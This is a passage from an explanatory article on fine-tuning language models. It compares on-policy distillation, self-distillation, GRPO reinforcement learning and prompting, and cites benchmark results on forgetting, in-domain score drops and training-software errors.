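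On-policy distillation does not remove the problem of mismatch either. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the best-performing teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was the least effective for a 1.7-billion-parameter student. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* that the teacher's predictions also become less confident, and so guide the student less, as the student's text gets longer. This matters most for reasoning models. Adding a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average over six maths and code tests by 2.57 points.

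Single-token corrections also never show the student how to finish fixing a mistake. In the counting problem, the teacher might favour "Wait" after the student writes 53, but it doesn't write out the subtraction. *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the teacher write whole corrected steps that continue the student's text, and reports scoring 13.4 points higher than token-level distillation on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. All these results compare one training method with another, so they don't show whether on-policy distillation keeps a strong student from getting worse in the domain it is trained on.

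*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) notes that distillation generally needs a stronger teacher. On-policy self-distillation creates one by giving a copy of the student extra information, such as the solution. Kim and colleagues found that this extra information can make the student worse, even though the student generates all the training text. Their DeepSeek model's score fell by about 40% on AIME24 and 15% on AMC23 when the copy was given complete solutions. Giving the copy solutions without their reasoning traces reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. The student's and the copy's predictions differed two to seven times as much at words like "wait" and "hmm" as at the average token, so training corrected expressions of doubt most heavily. Prompting the copy to express more uncertainty did not prevent the loss, and a lower learning rate only delayed it.

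Yet on-policy self-distillation has raised scores in chemistry while making answers shorter. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the chemistry data, which had only six main types of question. They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with written reasoning switched off, on between 1 and 512 maths problems. On sets of up to 128, its score on the training problems rose quickly while its answers became up to eight times shorter. But the fewer problems it had trained on, the more its scores fell on AIME24 and MATH-500. A model can therefore improve on held-out questions that closely resemble its training set while getting worse at the rest of the domain.

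### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher if a program can check the final answer. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model attempts the counting problem eight times and gets the correct answer, 47, twice. The average is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. The updated model then writes new attempts.

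Unlike rejection sampling, reinforcement learning also uses the wrong attempts. But if all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model still learns nothing from it, because each attempt's score equals the average. More attempts help. In experiments by Wu, Li and colleagues, raising the number of attempts from 16 to 64 lifted the untuned model's score after reinforcement learning from 63.2 to 67.1 on AIME24 and from 54.3 to 60.5 on AIME25.

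The instruct model was already strong, and those gains were about ten times as large as the gains from own-answer SFT. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's AIME24 score only slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0, and left Qwen3-8B's largely unchanged. It caused no in-domain drop in either reasoning model.

Reinforcement learning also causes much less forgetting than SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained instruct models on one task and measured the average change in performance on several others. The SFT answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and were all correct. One of the tasks, Countdown, is a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic.

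| Model and trained task | Gain on task, SFT | Gain on task, GRPO | Change elsewhere, SFT | Change elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 18.4 | −27.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 14.6 | −38.5 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 60.4 | −36.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 17.0 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 8.4 | −14.6 | −0.2 |
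| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | −29.2 | +0.3 |

To find the reason, they changed one part of the method at a time. Removing the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made little difference in most cases. A simpler method that doesn't compare attempts with a group average learned less but caused similarly little forgetting. The remaining possible explanation was the source of the training text. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when the model wrote them all before training began. When the model wrote a fresh set at the start of each epoch, forgetting was mild or absent, and two sizes of Qwen2.5 matched or beat ordinary SFT on the trained task.

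A likely reason is that training changes the model, so its earlier answers are no longer typical of it. After an epoch on the same 800 solutions, the model gives those wordings more probability than it otherwise would, and a second epoch raises that probability further. This fits Sheikh's finding that a model trained eight times on its own solutions was much easier to damage later than one trained on each solution once.

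Errors in common training software can exaggerate SFT's disadvantage. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSpeed, a widely used program, could silently discard most of each batch's corrections when it stored part of the training state outside the graphics processor. Another error gave short and long groups of answers the wrong weights. Fixing both raised the SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over six tests, from 48.3 to 54.0. Adding reinforcement learning still helped. On six maths tests, correctly run SFT averaged 52.2, while SFT followed by GRPO averaged 57.0, higher than every method in the comparison that mixes SFT and reinforcement learning. These were base models with much to learn, so the result doesn't show that software errors caused any in-domain drop, but a comparison that relies on a poor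 SFT score needs to rule them out.

### Leaving the model untuned

A developer can also leave the model untuned and put the reference material in the prompt. This option makes the most sense when the model is already good at the task. In programming, only training on TESSY's answers clearly improved Qwen3-8B. In medicine, putting two worked examples in the prompt helped the untuned Qwen3-8B as much as the best fine-tuning by Ferrazzi and colleagues.

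The gain can be very large when the prompt contains the information needed to answer the question. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the right software tool for 42% of requests without a demonstration in its prompt and for 100% with one. But each demonstration was a correct response to the same request, so the 100% shows that the model can follow a given answer. It doesn't show how well the model would handle new requests when given demonstrations of similar ones.

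A demonstration in the prompt moved the model's predictions 0.68 nats from its ordinary ones, while SFT on the same demonstrations moved them 1.26 nats (a nat is the unit of the natural-logarithm loss used throughout). The prompt's effect also disappears once the prompt is removed.

Prompting fails when the model can't use the material. Wu, Li and colleagues got only a small net gain from human-written hints on olympiad problems. The untuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed most of the CL-bench tasks even though each prompt contained the rules it needed, and fine-tuning on teachers' answers helped. Worked examples can even hurt performance, as they did for a small Llama base model on medical calculations.

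Prompting therefore suits a strong model whose errors come from missing facts, rules or specifications that the developer can look up for each new question. Fine-tuning is more useful when the model has the information but applies it badly. Fine-tuning also saves compute at high volume, since adding 2,000 tokens of references to each of 100,000 requests means processing 200 million extra tokens.

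A fair test compares three options on the same held-out questions: the untuned model with its best prompt, the untuned model with the most relevant reference answers from the training set in its prompt, and the tuned model. The references must not include answers to the test questions. If the tuned model doesn't beat both of the others by more than the noise, prompting is the safer choice, because a developer can fix a bad reference in a prompt immediately, but correcting its effect on the weights requires another round of training.
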